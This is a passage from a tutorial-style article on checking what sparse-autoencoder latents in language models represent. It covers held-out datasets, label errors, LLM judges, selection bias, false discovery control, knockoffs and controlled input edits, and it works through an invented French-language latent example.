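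In ordinary cross-validation, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Under this test, a probe trained to separate malicious from benign prompts using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time and trained the probe on the others. On the pooled held-out prompts, the AUROC was 0.912, so the share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models in the study, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

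Single-class datasets don't account for the whole drop. Accuracy on one dataset that was half malicious fell from 94.5% on its own test split to 69.1% when the probe had never trained on that dataset. Pooling scores from separately trained probes may account for some of the drop. Fomin had to rank these scores together because a single-class dataset has no AUROC of its own, and the best threshold varied between datasets from 0.01 to 0.73. But in datasets that contained both classes, where one probe supplied all the scores for a dataset, the AUROC was still as low as 0.655.

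A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the SAE latents with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% by guessing. This shows that the activations contain enough information for a shortcut, but not that the probe uses one. Fomin tested this more directly by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points when 16 random directions were deleted, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The directions that carry information about the source and the target seem to overlap, which makes it hard to remove the source information without losing some of the rest.

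To find out which latents depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared their weights in the probe. With $w_j$ for the weight of latent $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ for its weight after training without dataset $i$, the retention of the latent is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the latent's weight depends little on any single dataset. Fomin called a latent a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts fired about equally on malicious and benign prompts. The other six separated the two well, so comparing firing rates would not have flagged them. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

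The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 gives 14% and a threshold of 0.7 gives 56%.

Correlated latents could also produce unstable weights. Suppose two latents fire on nearly the same prompts and the probe gives each a weight of 1. Leaving out one dataset might change the weights to 0.4 and 1.6. Prompts on which both latents fire equally would keep the same score, because the weights still sum to 2, but the first latent would now have a retention of 0.4 and count as a shortcut. Taking the minimum retention over 18 datasets makes this kind of error more likely. If a harmless latent had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.5 each time, it would have about a 60% chance of doing so at least once.

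Fomin's results suggest that correlation plays some part. Removing all 14 shortcuts lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other latents compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. But the shortcuts also did worse on measures that involve no other latent. Their firing rates varied more between datasets, and their firing was less informative about the label, so correlation is unlikely to explain all of them. A more direct test would compute each latent's separation score on its own, leaving out one dataset at a time, because neighbouring latents can't lower that score.

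The French latent has no weight in a probe, but the researcher can still hold out whole sources. They can choose the top latent on encyclopedias, novels and forum posts, test it on court judgments, and then repeat this with each of the other sources held out. If a different latent ranks first each time, the choice depends on the sources. Fomin warns that datasets built by similar methods will make the held-out result look too good, so the sources have to differ.

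### Dates and word lists

Accurate metadata can still mislead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 labelled datasets and looked for the single latent that best separated the classes in each. One dataset divides newspaper headlines by whether they appeared during Barack Obama's presidency. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.782, and its automatic description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". The dates were correct, but the latent probably responds to something about how the headlines were written or stored that happened to differ between the two groups.

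Using a list of French words to label text as French would include English sentences containing "pain", "chat" or "coin", which are words in both languages, and would miss short French sentences that use none of the listed words. The larger problem is that these errors depend on the listed words. If the list contains "une", a latent for that word will look like a latent for French, however much text the researcher chooses with the same list. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs French sentences without any listed words and English sentences that contain some.

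Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent of this kind using a dataset that labels English sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room". The latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages and found that the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and not active at all on the French one. These results are consistent with a latent for the English phrase but not with one for living rooms in general, a distinction that the original labels could not test.

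### What annotators decide

Even human labels can be arbitrary, because annotators follow guidelines that draw boundaries where a language has none. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied latents in Llama 3 8B with GUM, an English corpus in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. For each of the 17 tags, they took the smallest group of top-ranked latents that covered 95% of the tag's words, counting a word as covered if at least one latent in the group was active on it. On new text, most groups still covered about 95% of their tag's words, but they also fired on words with many other tags. The groups averaged 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that a group fires only on its own tag and 0.06 means that it fires on all tags equally.

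Part of this off-category firing may come from the tags. In GUM, "like", "well" and "God" are tagged as interjections in some contexts and as other parts of speech in others. "After" and "since" are prepositions or conjunctions depending on what follows. A latent that responds to the word "since" will therefore fire on tokens with two different tags, and the researcher will count its activations on one of them as errors.

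To test how much the words alone explained, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random tag and trained a probe on these tags. It reached an accuracy of 0.54, against 0.88 for the real tags, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. This conclusion is less certain because a probe on the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model uses any context, also reached 0.88. This result suggests that a part-of-speech category in English is fairly close to a list of words.

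Annotators also make mistakes, and a latent can help to find them. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a widely used set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. When they read sentences that activated the latent but were labelled grammatical, many looked ungrammatical. They then asked three large language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent's predictions matched the vote more often than those of either a probe on 128 latents or an ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

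The 25% figure is probably too high. In an earlier validation of CoLA, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. CoLA's sentences come from linguistics publications, and many are odd but grammatical. The latent and the three judges all come from models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so they might flag the same unusual sentences as errors. The SAE was also unnecessary, because a simple logistic regression found the same suspicious labels.

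Correcting such errors only in texts where the feature and the label disagree favours the feature. Suppose 1,000 texts are labelled "French" and 1,000 "German", 10% of each label is wrong, and a useless latent fires on half of all texts regardless of language. A researcher checks the 500 "French" texts that do not activate the latent and relabels the 50 that are German, then checks the 500 "German" texts that do activate it and relabels the 50 that are French. The latent now fires on 55% of the texts labelled French and 45% of those labelled German. Checking an equally large random sample of the texts where feature and label agree would show that they contain errors at the same rate.

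### Asking a language model

A language model can label a million texts in the time a person needs for a few hundred. Two numbers describe its errors: sensitivity, the share of French pages that it calls French, and specificity, the share of other pages that it correctly calls not French. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from a sample with human labels and then correct the judge's total. If the judge gives a share $\hat p$ of texts a positive label, the corrected share is

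$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the contamination formula solved for the mixture instead of the firing rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 labels 12.2% of the Swiss pages French, the estimated true share is 10%. The human sample also has to be reasonably large. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 30% positive labels, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human labels, however many texts the judge classifies.

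The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between groups of texts. Suppose the researcher measured a specificity of 0.99 on encyclopedia pages and used it for the Swiss sites. The estimated share of French would be 11.9% instead of 10%, and the corrected firing rate on German would be 2.1% instead of 4%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large changes of this kind when a third model judged two models' answers to the same biology questions. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. This value was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The worse the judge, the more any mismatch in the error rates distorts the estimate. In one biology comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model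 was worse. When testing a feature, the comparison categories take the place of the two models, so each category needs its own human labels. The same applies when a judge decides which edited texts to keep.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the labels. Fomin gave one judge model four instructions for the same 10,054 prompts. Depending on the instructions, the model flagged between 11% and 93% of the malicious prompts and between 0.5% and 18.9% of the benign ones. A category labelled by a judge therefore depends on the judge's prompt, which the researcher should publish with the results.

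### Text made to order

Language models can generate text that few people collect, such as Romanian forum posts about gardening, and can produce 500 examples in a few minutes. The generated text tends to be typical of its category and to share the model's writing habits, which can confound a comparison if only one side is generated.

A trivial difference can separate human from generated text. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts used by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The generated texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Because the probes read only the activation at the last token, that one character could account for much of the result. A researcher who compared collected French text with generated German text might choose this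 latent and label it "French".

Hand-built templates also introduce artefacts. Bondielli and colleagues tested their latents on short sentences such as "I see the dog" and found that some responded to the first token of a sentence, whatever its part of speech. They confirmed this by adding a word at the front, which moved the activity to that word. If every test sentence begins with "I" and contains no other pronoun, a latent that responds to first tokens can't be distinguished from one that responds to pronouns.

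Generating both sides with the same instructions removes the crudest differences between them. The researcher should also collect a small natural sample for each generated category and compare the firing rates. If the French latent fires on 3% of generated Romanian and 30% of Romanian from real forums, the generated sentences were probably too clean, and the researcher should report the 30% rate.

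### Labels from the model's own behaviour

Some target properties describe the model rather than the text, such as whether the model knows an answer or is unsure of one. Annotators can't label these, so researchers infer the labels from the model's behaviour, as Ferrando and colleagues did when they sorted entities into known and unknown. But behaviour has several causes at once. A model that gives a wrong answer is often also uncertain, so a latent chosen by comparing right and wrong answers might track either error or uncertainty.

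Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two. They ran about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. An answer was correct if the model's most probable option was right. For uncertainty they took the entropy of the probabilities of the four options,

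$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all four are equal. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and they dropped the rest.

They then compared each latent's activation on uncertain and confident answers, using only correct answers, to find latents for uncertainty. They also compared its activation on wrong and correct answers, using only confident answers, to find latents for incorrectness. In Llama, 700 latents were significantly more active only on the uncertain answers, 255 only on the wrong ones, and 102 on both.

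The three groups also differed when Patel and colleagues set latents to zero while the model was answering. Removing a single latent for uncertainty could lower Llama's accuracy by up to 10 points, but removing a latent for incorrectness usually had no noticeable effect. Of the 102 latents that passed both tests, they chose 55 whose individual removal reduced entropy without hurting accuracy. Removing these together raised accuracy on new questions from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Comparing only right and wrong answers would not have separated the latents for incorrectness from those that passed both tests.

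The incorrectness group is the least secure. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the two extreme quarters, 90% of Llama's latents for both properties kept their classification, but only 7.5% of those for incorrectness did. They also tested thousands of latents at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Since they kept only latents that were more active on wrong answers, about 2.5% of unrelated latents would pass by chance. If 10,000 latents were active often enough to test, that would yield about 250, close to the 255 they found. Chance would also explain why removing these latents had no effect and why they barely predicted correctness on new questions.

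Correctness is an imperfect proxy for knowledge, because a model that knows nothing can still guess the right answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time. If Llama's 61.9% came from knowing some answers and guessing the rest at random, it would know 49% and guess another 13% correctly, so about a fifth of the "correct" category would be lucky guesses. Patel and colleagues add that their labels do not control for a question's difficulty or subject. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would catch many of the lucky guesses, and comparing right and wrong answers within one subject would control for subject.

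### One model in every role

A researcher can use one language model for the whole test. The model names a latent "French" based on the sentences that activate it most strongly, writes 100 French sentences and 100 others, and labels each one as fitting the name or not. The same error can then affect all three steps. Suppose the latent fires only on formal French. If the model writes 100 formal French sentences and labels them all as French, the latent might fire on 95 of them, and the test would not show that it fails to fire on informal French, such as text messages.

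This loop is not fully circular, because the activations come from the tested network and the language model cannot influence them. If the model had named the latent "Romance languages", the latent would not have activated on the model's Spanish sentences and the name would have failed. In Ma and colleagues' search, one model both guessed what a latent detected and wrote the counterexamples, and all 248 latents failed. The loop does hide errors that the model repeats in each role.

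A loose definition can cause labelling errors. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model's decisions about whether a latent's description applies to a text as ground truth. The model is prompted to count the description as present if the text has the property "or is related to the feature's concept". An English article about France is related to French, so it would count as a positive, and a latent for French text that correctly stayed inactive on it would be scored as a miss.

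Labels made independently of a latent's description can reveal that the description is poor. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a dataset labelled by country, the latent picked out Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Test sentences written from the description would have been about scientists, and some might well have activated the latent because they contained Italian surnames.

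It helps to give the three jobs to different models and to hide from the judge whether the latent activated. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so at least some of the labels should come from elsewhere. This is easy for languages, because published translations of one novel supply the same content in French, Italian, Romanian and Polish, and the language of each is already known. Texts don't come labelled for a target such as sarcasm, so the researcher needs people to label a few hundred of them, drawn from every category and including both texts that activate the latent and texts that don't.

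## Measuring the response in every category

After checking the labels, the researcher can run the whole panel through the language model and record the French latent's activation on every sentence. In the invented example, each category has 1,000 sentences, and the German rate already accounts for the stray French pages. The last column gives the AUROC for separating encyclopedia French from each of the other languages or subjects using only whether the latent fires.

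| Category | Firing rate | AUROC, French against this category |
|---|---|---|
| French | 92% | |
| French without accents | 90% | |
| Spanish | 81% | 0.555 |
| Italian | 84% | 0.540 |
| Romanian | 75% | 0.585 |
| German | 4% | 0.940 |
| Polish | 3% | 0.945 |
| English about France | 2% | 0.950 |

Most of the explanations on the researcher's list fail. A latent for accented letters would rarely fire on French without accents, but this one fires on 90% of it. Half of those sentences come from novels and forum posts, so a latent for encyclopedia phrasing would have fired on only about 47% of them. The low rates on German and Polish count against "not English", and the low rate on English about France counts against "France as a subject". "French" fails too, because the latent fires on Italian almost as often as on French.

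"Romance language" fits best, although it predicted about 92% for Romanian and the measured rate is 75%. The standard error of a rate from 1,000 sentences is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise.

### Strength, threshold and length

A firing rate counts a barely positive activation the same as a very strong one. The researcher should therefore also record the mean activation among the sentences that activate the latent, and preferably the whole distribution. Suppose that the latent's peak activation on a French sentence, when it fires at all, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. If $r$ is the firing rate and $m$ is this mean, the share of sentences above a threshold $t$ is

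$$r\,e^{-t/m}$$

The table compares French with two possible results for Italian. Here the AUROC uses the strength of the activation.

| | Above 0 | Mean when active | Above 5 | AUROC, French against this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 92% | 5 | 34% | |
| Italian, equally strong | 84% | 5 | 31% | 0.54 |
| Italian, weaker | 84% | 1.5 | 3% | 0.75 |

If the latent fires more weakly on Italian than on French, the conclusion depends on the threshold. Above 0, the latent appears to respond to Romance languages. Above 5, it fires on 34% of French and 3% of Italian, so a researcher who used only that threshold might call it a French latent, even though it misses 66% of French. It is better to publish the rates at several thresholds, and to fix any single threshold before running the comparison categories. In the rest of the example, the latent fires about as strongly on Italian as on French.

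Text length also changes the rate, because a text counts as active if the latent fires on any one token, and longer texts have more tokens. If each English token had an independent 0.1% chance of activating the latent, the latent would fire on 2% of 20-token sentences and 39% of 500-token pages. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens removes this difference.

### One bad category in a large pool

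Researchers often pool all the negatives and report one AUROC. Because every negative is equally likely to be drawn, the pooled value is just a weighted average,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{pool}} = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{AUROC}_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of the negatives that come from category $c$. Suppose a panel has ten negative languages of equal size, and the latent fires on 84% of Italian and 3% of each of the others. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, which most people would accept, and the AUROC against Italian is 0.54.

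Reporting the lowest AUROC next to the average would reveal the problem. But the lowest of many values is partly due to chance, so each category needs enough texts to keep the error in its AUROC small.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, used a pooled comparison of this kind. They built a system of language-model agents that searches for latents matching a request, such as "Spanish", and refines their descriptions. To check the latents it found for five language groups, they compared the mean activation on prompts from each group with the mean on random control prompts. The difference was significant in all five (p < 0.0001). But if few of the random prompts were in neighbouring languages, a latent that responds to both Spanish and Italian would pass the test for either language.

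One of their cases shows why separate rates are useful. A language model that read the strongest examples for a latent in Gemma 2 described it as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agents then tested rival descriptions, each on 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not. The best-ranked descriptions all mentioned informal French, but they also still mentioned technology. Rates for informal French about cooking and for English about troubleshooting would show whether the latent needs both properties. Each rate should come from more than 12 prompts, because a rate from 12 can have a standard error of 14 percentage points.

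### Precision in ordinary text

The categories in the panel are equally large, but in ordinary text they are not. A corpus of 10,000 texts might be 2% French, 6% other Romance languages and 92% something else. The latent fires on 92% of the French texts, 80% of the other Romance texts (the average of Spanish, Italian and Romanian) and 2% of the rest, so it would fire on 184 French texts, 480 other Romance texts and 184 others, or 848 in total.

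Precision is the share of these 848 texts that fit a proposed name. It is 22% for "French" (184 of 848) and 78% for "Romance language" (664 of 848). On the original contrast, which had equal numbers of French and English sentences, the precision of "French" was 0.92/(0.92 + 0.02), or 98%. The latent is the same in both cases, so the drop from 98% to 22% comes from the change in the mix of text.

Even the better name is wrong for 184 texts, because a 2% rate produces many errors when it applies to 92% of the corpus. These are the texts to read next. Some may be English with French phrases, and some may be mislabelled.

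### Scores that reward the wrong name

The same corpus can be used to compare names. Suppose that 12% of it is in non-Romance foreign languages, such as German and Polish, and that the latent also fires on 2% of this text. "Not English" then covers 20% of the corpus. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the precision and the firing rate on texts that fit the name, and the last column is the Pearson correlation between fitting the name and activating the latent.

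| Name | Precision | Firing rate where the name fits | AUROC | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 22% | 92% | 0.926 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Romance language | 78% | 83% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Not English | 81% | 34% | 0.662 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Precision is highest for "not English", which is too broad, while the firing rate and the AUROC are highest for "French", which is too narrow. Only F1 and the correlation are highest for "Romance language".

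Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern when they deleted half of each unit's correct labels or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every test, both on real units and on simulated ones that matched their labels perfectly.

When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, precision did not fall for any unit, because extra labels cannot reduce the share of activating inputs that carry one. (They call this score "recall", since they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction.) The firing rate on labelled inputs often failed to detect deleted labels, falling for only 46% of real units. The AUROC, computed as in this example, fell for 53%, and the difference in mean activation for 60%. Researchers also use that difference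 to choose latents, so both the choice and the check can favour narrow names.

The five scores that passed were F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. For that curve, Oikarinen and colleagues again treated the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. Accuracy failed both tests. In the French corpus, for example, a latent that never fired would be 98% accurate as a detector of French.

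Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. In the simulations, when a concept covered more than 10% of the inputs, every score except precision passed the test with added labels. SAE latents are usually much rarer than that. Oikarinen and colleagues did not include any in these tests, but the effect of rarity follows from how the scores are calculated, so it should be stronger for SAE latents.

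The choice of texts can also make a good scoring metric fail. A common shortcut is to take half the sample from the strongest activations and half at random. Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed on 25 top inputs plus 25 random ones. For the French latent, nearly all of the 25 top texts would be in Romance languages, so they would fit "Romance language" and "not English" equally well. Of the 25 random texts, about five would not be in English, and two of those would be in Romance languages, so only the other three would distinguish the two names.

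Oikarinen and colleagues also scored units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked how well each metric ranked correct names above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.76 for AUROC. They suggest that F1 loses information by reducing each activation to on or off, and that no single cut-off suits every unit. Passing all of these tests is a minimum requirement, since they check only for names that are too broad or too narrow.

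### The best of 131,072

All the rates so far describe a latent that the researcher picked for its high score, and picking the top scorer from a long list inflates its score. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used have 131,072 latents per layer. Suppose each latent fired on half of all sentences, regardless of language and independently of the others. With 50 French and 50 English sentences, each latent's separation score would have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the best of the 131,072 would score about 0.44. With 1,000 sentences per language, the best would score only about 0.10, so luck would not explain a score of 0.90 on that much text.

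Selection also inflates the scores of latents that really do separate the languages. If 100 latents each fire on 82% of French sentences and 2% of English ones, their true score is 0.80. On a sample of 50 sentences per language, the best of them will score about 0.93. The researcher will report that score, but someone who repeats the measurement on new text will get about 0.80.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

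Neuroscientists argued about this in 2009, over functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in around 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers typically picked out the voxels that responded to some contrast and then analysed them further, often using the same recordings. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 57 used the same recordings for both steps at least once, and they could not rule it out in another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the resulting distortion may often be small.

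It can also be very large. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the recordings to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They split the recordings only after this selection, using the odd-numbered runs to train a classifier and the even-numbered runs to test it. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the recordings with random numbers.

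When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. A researcher who picks 100 latents on a whole dataset and then cross-validates a probe on them makes the same mistake. To avoid it, the researcher has to select the latents again in every fold, using only that fold's training texts.

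Their other example bears directly on the French panel. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D, and selected voxels by the difference between A and D. They then compared A with B in the selected voxels. Although there was no true difference, the result was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels whose noise happened to be high in condition A were more likely to be selected, so activity looked higher in A than in B.

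A could be French, B Italian and D English, for instance. If the researcher chooses a latent by comparing French with English, and then compares its rate on those same French sentences with its rate on new Italian ones, the French rate will be too high. In the example with 100 good latents and 50 sentences per language, the chosen latent would fire on about 94% of the French sentences, although its true rate is 82%. Even if it fired on exactly 82% of the Italian sentences, its French rate would appear 12 points higher. The comparison therefore needs new French text as well as new Italian text.

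A filter that ignores the labels can also introduce bias. Suppose a researcher has many more French sentences than English ones, and first keeps the latents with the highest sum of mean activations on the two languages. The English means are noisier, so the filter tends to keep latents whose English mean is too high by chance, and later comparisons will understate the preference for French. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that equal group sizes remove this bias when the observations are independent.

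Dropping texts after looking at the results is another form of the problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists removing outliers and dividing data into subgroups among the common routes to circular analysis. Checking the labels of only the German sentences that activate the latent, then dropping the doubtful ones, would lower the German rate in the same way.

### Shuffled labels and false discoveries

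To see what score luck alone would produce, the researcher can shuffle the French and English labels, repeat the entire selection, and record the score of the best latent. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ produce a best score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If none of 199 shuffles reaches 0.90, then $p = 0.005$. The researcher has to repeat every step of the selection after each shuffle, since shuffling labels for the winning latent alone would ignore the search that found it. If many sentences come from the same article, the researcher should shuffle labels by article.

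A researcher who wants a list of latents, not just the best one, can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the list that has no real association with the label. The usual method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. With 10,000 latents and $q = 0.05$, a list of 100 requires the hundredth p-value to be at most 0.0005. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied this correction after comparing each group of prompts with all the others. They also required a minimum size of difference, because with enough text even a negligible one becomes significant.

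None of this helps to separate French from Romance. Shuffling the labels destroys every difference between the two sets of sentences, including differences in accents and subject matter, so it only provides a baseline for no difference at all. A Romance latent really is associated with the label "French" when all the negatives are English, so it belongs on the list.

### Knockoffs

Many latents fire on nearly the same texts, so it is hard to tell which of them belong on such a list. A statistical method called knockoffs addresses this by pairing every latent with a fake counterpart. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to sentiment in film reviews, using 4,096 labelled sentences and an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

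Enkhbayar first kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. A random procedure then generated a twin for each, with the same correlations to the other latents but with no information about sentiment beyond what the originals already contain. A logistic regression predicted sentiment from all 1,024 columns at once, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its twin, the statistic is

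$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction should be interchangeable with its twin, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless latents lie above $t$. Write $n_-(t)$ for the number of latents whose statistic is $-t$ or lower, and $n_+(t)$ for the number whose statistic is $t$ or higher. The method sets the threshold at the smallest $t$ for which

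$$1 + n_-(t) \le q\,n_+(t)$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents therefore had a statistic of $-0.158$ or lower, because 12 would have made the left side 13, above the limit of 12.9.

The guarantee requires that exchanging any set of latents with their twins leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the twins from a Gaussian model with the latents' estimated means and correlations, but SAE latents are never negative and are usually exactly zero, while Gaussian variables can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. A regression may therefore treat a sparse column and its dense copy differently even if neither is related to sentiment. The method also needs more sentences than latents to estimate the correlations, so Enkhbayar kept only 512 latents, which may have excluded some that respond rarely but strongly.

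Some of Enkhbayar's conclusions go further than the method supports. Enkhbayar says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 latents are false discoveries, but the method only limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so the share in a single list can be higher. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. However, the regression only measures what a latent adds to the others, so a latent that tracks sentiment well but duplicates its neighbours can fail. Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative statistics as misleading, although negative values are expected by chance under this method.

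The paper reports the regression's accuracy only on its training sentences (77.4%) and gives results from only one random seed. The list could easily be tested by generating the twins again and counting how many of the 129 latents reappear. Enkhbayar says that the method doesn't explain what a selected latent represents. On the French contrast, for example, it could correctly select the Romance latent without showing that the latent represents Romance languages in general.

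### Categories as a sample

The researcher now knows that the latent rarely fires on German or Polish. The claim that it rarely fires on any language outside the Romance family covers hundreds of languages, but the evidence comes only from those two and English. Testing another thousand German sentences would make the German rate more precise but wouldn't extend the evidence to other languages.

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this error in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Experimenters would show the same few words to many people, check that an effect was consistent from person to person, and then claim that it held for the whole language. Clark argued that because words differ from one another as people do, the statistics should treat both as samples. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored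 variation among either people or words could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more.

The error has persisted. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that the conclusions of brain-imaging studies usually apply, strictly, only to the particular faces or words used. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of a leading journal for a related mistake, treating measurements from the same animal or cell culture as independent. 12% of the papers contained this mistake, and another 36% may have.

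For a feature, the two sources of variation are the categories and the texts within them. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true category means, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of single texts within a category. With $C$ randomly chosen categories and $n$ texts in each, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Cn}}$$

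If $\sigma_b = 0.20$ and $\sigma_w = 0.40$, four categories of 1,000 texts each give a standard error of 0.100. Sixteen categories of 50 texts each give 0.052, with a fifth as many texts in total. Someone who treated the 4,000 texts as independent would report 0.006, about sixteen times too small.

The difference is even larger for confidence intervals, because four categories give a poor estimate of how much the response varies between categories. The 95% interval is about ±0.32 with four categories and ±0.11 with sixteen.

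Adding a language does cost more than adding a sentence, since somebody has to find the text and check its labels. If a new category costs as much as $k$ texts, the best number of texts per category for a fixed budget is

$$n = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{k}$$

If adding a language takes as much effort as adding 100 sentences, that comes to 20 sentences per language. Also getting a usable rate for each language requires more, because the standard error with 20 sentences can be as high as 11 percentage points.

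Whether to treat categories as a sample depends on the claim. *Statistical inferences* distinguishes narrow inference, where the groups in the study are the ones of interest, from broad inference, where they stand for others. "The latent fires on Italian" is a narrow claim that Italian sentences are enough to test, while "the latent fires on Romance languages" is broad because the languages tested stand for the rest of the family.

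An average can also misrepresent the categories it covers. The mean firing rate across Spanish, Italian, Romanian, German and Polish is 49%, but none of the five has a rate close to that. The three Romance languages are similar enough to average, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If they were a random sample from a roughly normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for one more Romance language would run from 57% to the maximum of 100%. These three languages therefore support predicting that the latent will fire on most Catalan sentences, but not that it will fire on 80% of them. They also aren't a random sample. All three are national languages with plenty of text online, so the interval may be too optimistic for Sardinian or Occitan, which the model has probably seen much less of.

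## Changing one property of the input at a time

The panel left "Romance language" as the best description of the latent, but Romance languages share both short grammatical words, such as "la" and "un", and thousands of longer words descended from Latin. Almost every ordinary Spanish or Italian sentence contains both, so testing more natural categories won't show which the latent responds to. The researcher has to write sentences that contain one without the other.

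Suppose the researcher takes 1,000 Spanish sentences, 810 of which activate the latent, and makes three edited copies of each. One sentence is "La profesora compró un libro" ("The teacher bought a book"). The first edit replaces its nouns and verbs with invented words, giving "La frelk strob un gwint". The second replaces the grammatical words instead, giving "Ske profesora compró ont libro". The third only swaps in Spanish synonyms, giving "La maestra adquirió un tomo".

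| Edit | Sentences that activate the latent afterwards | Stopped activating it | Started activating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns and verbs invented | 770 | 60 | 20 |
| Grammatical words invented | 130 | 690 | 10 |
| Synonyms | 800 | 35 | 25 |

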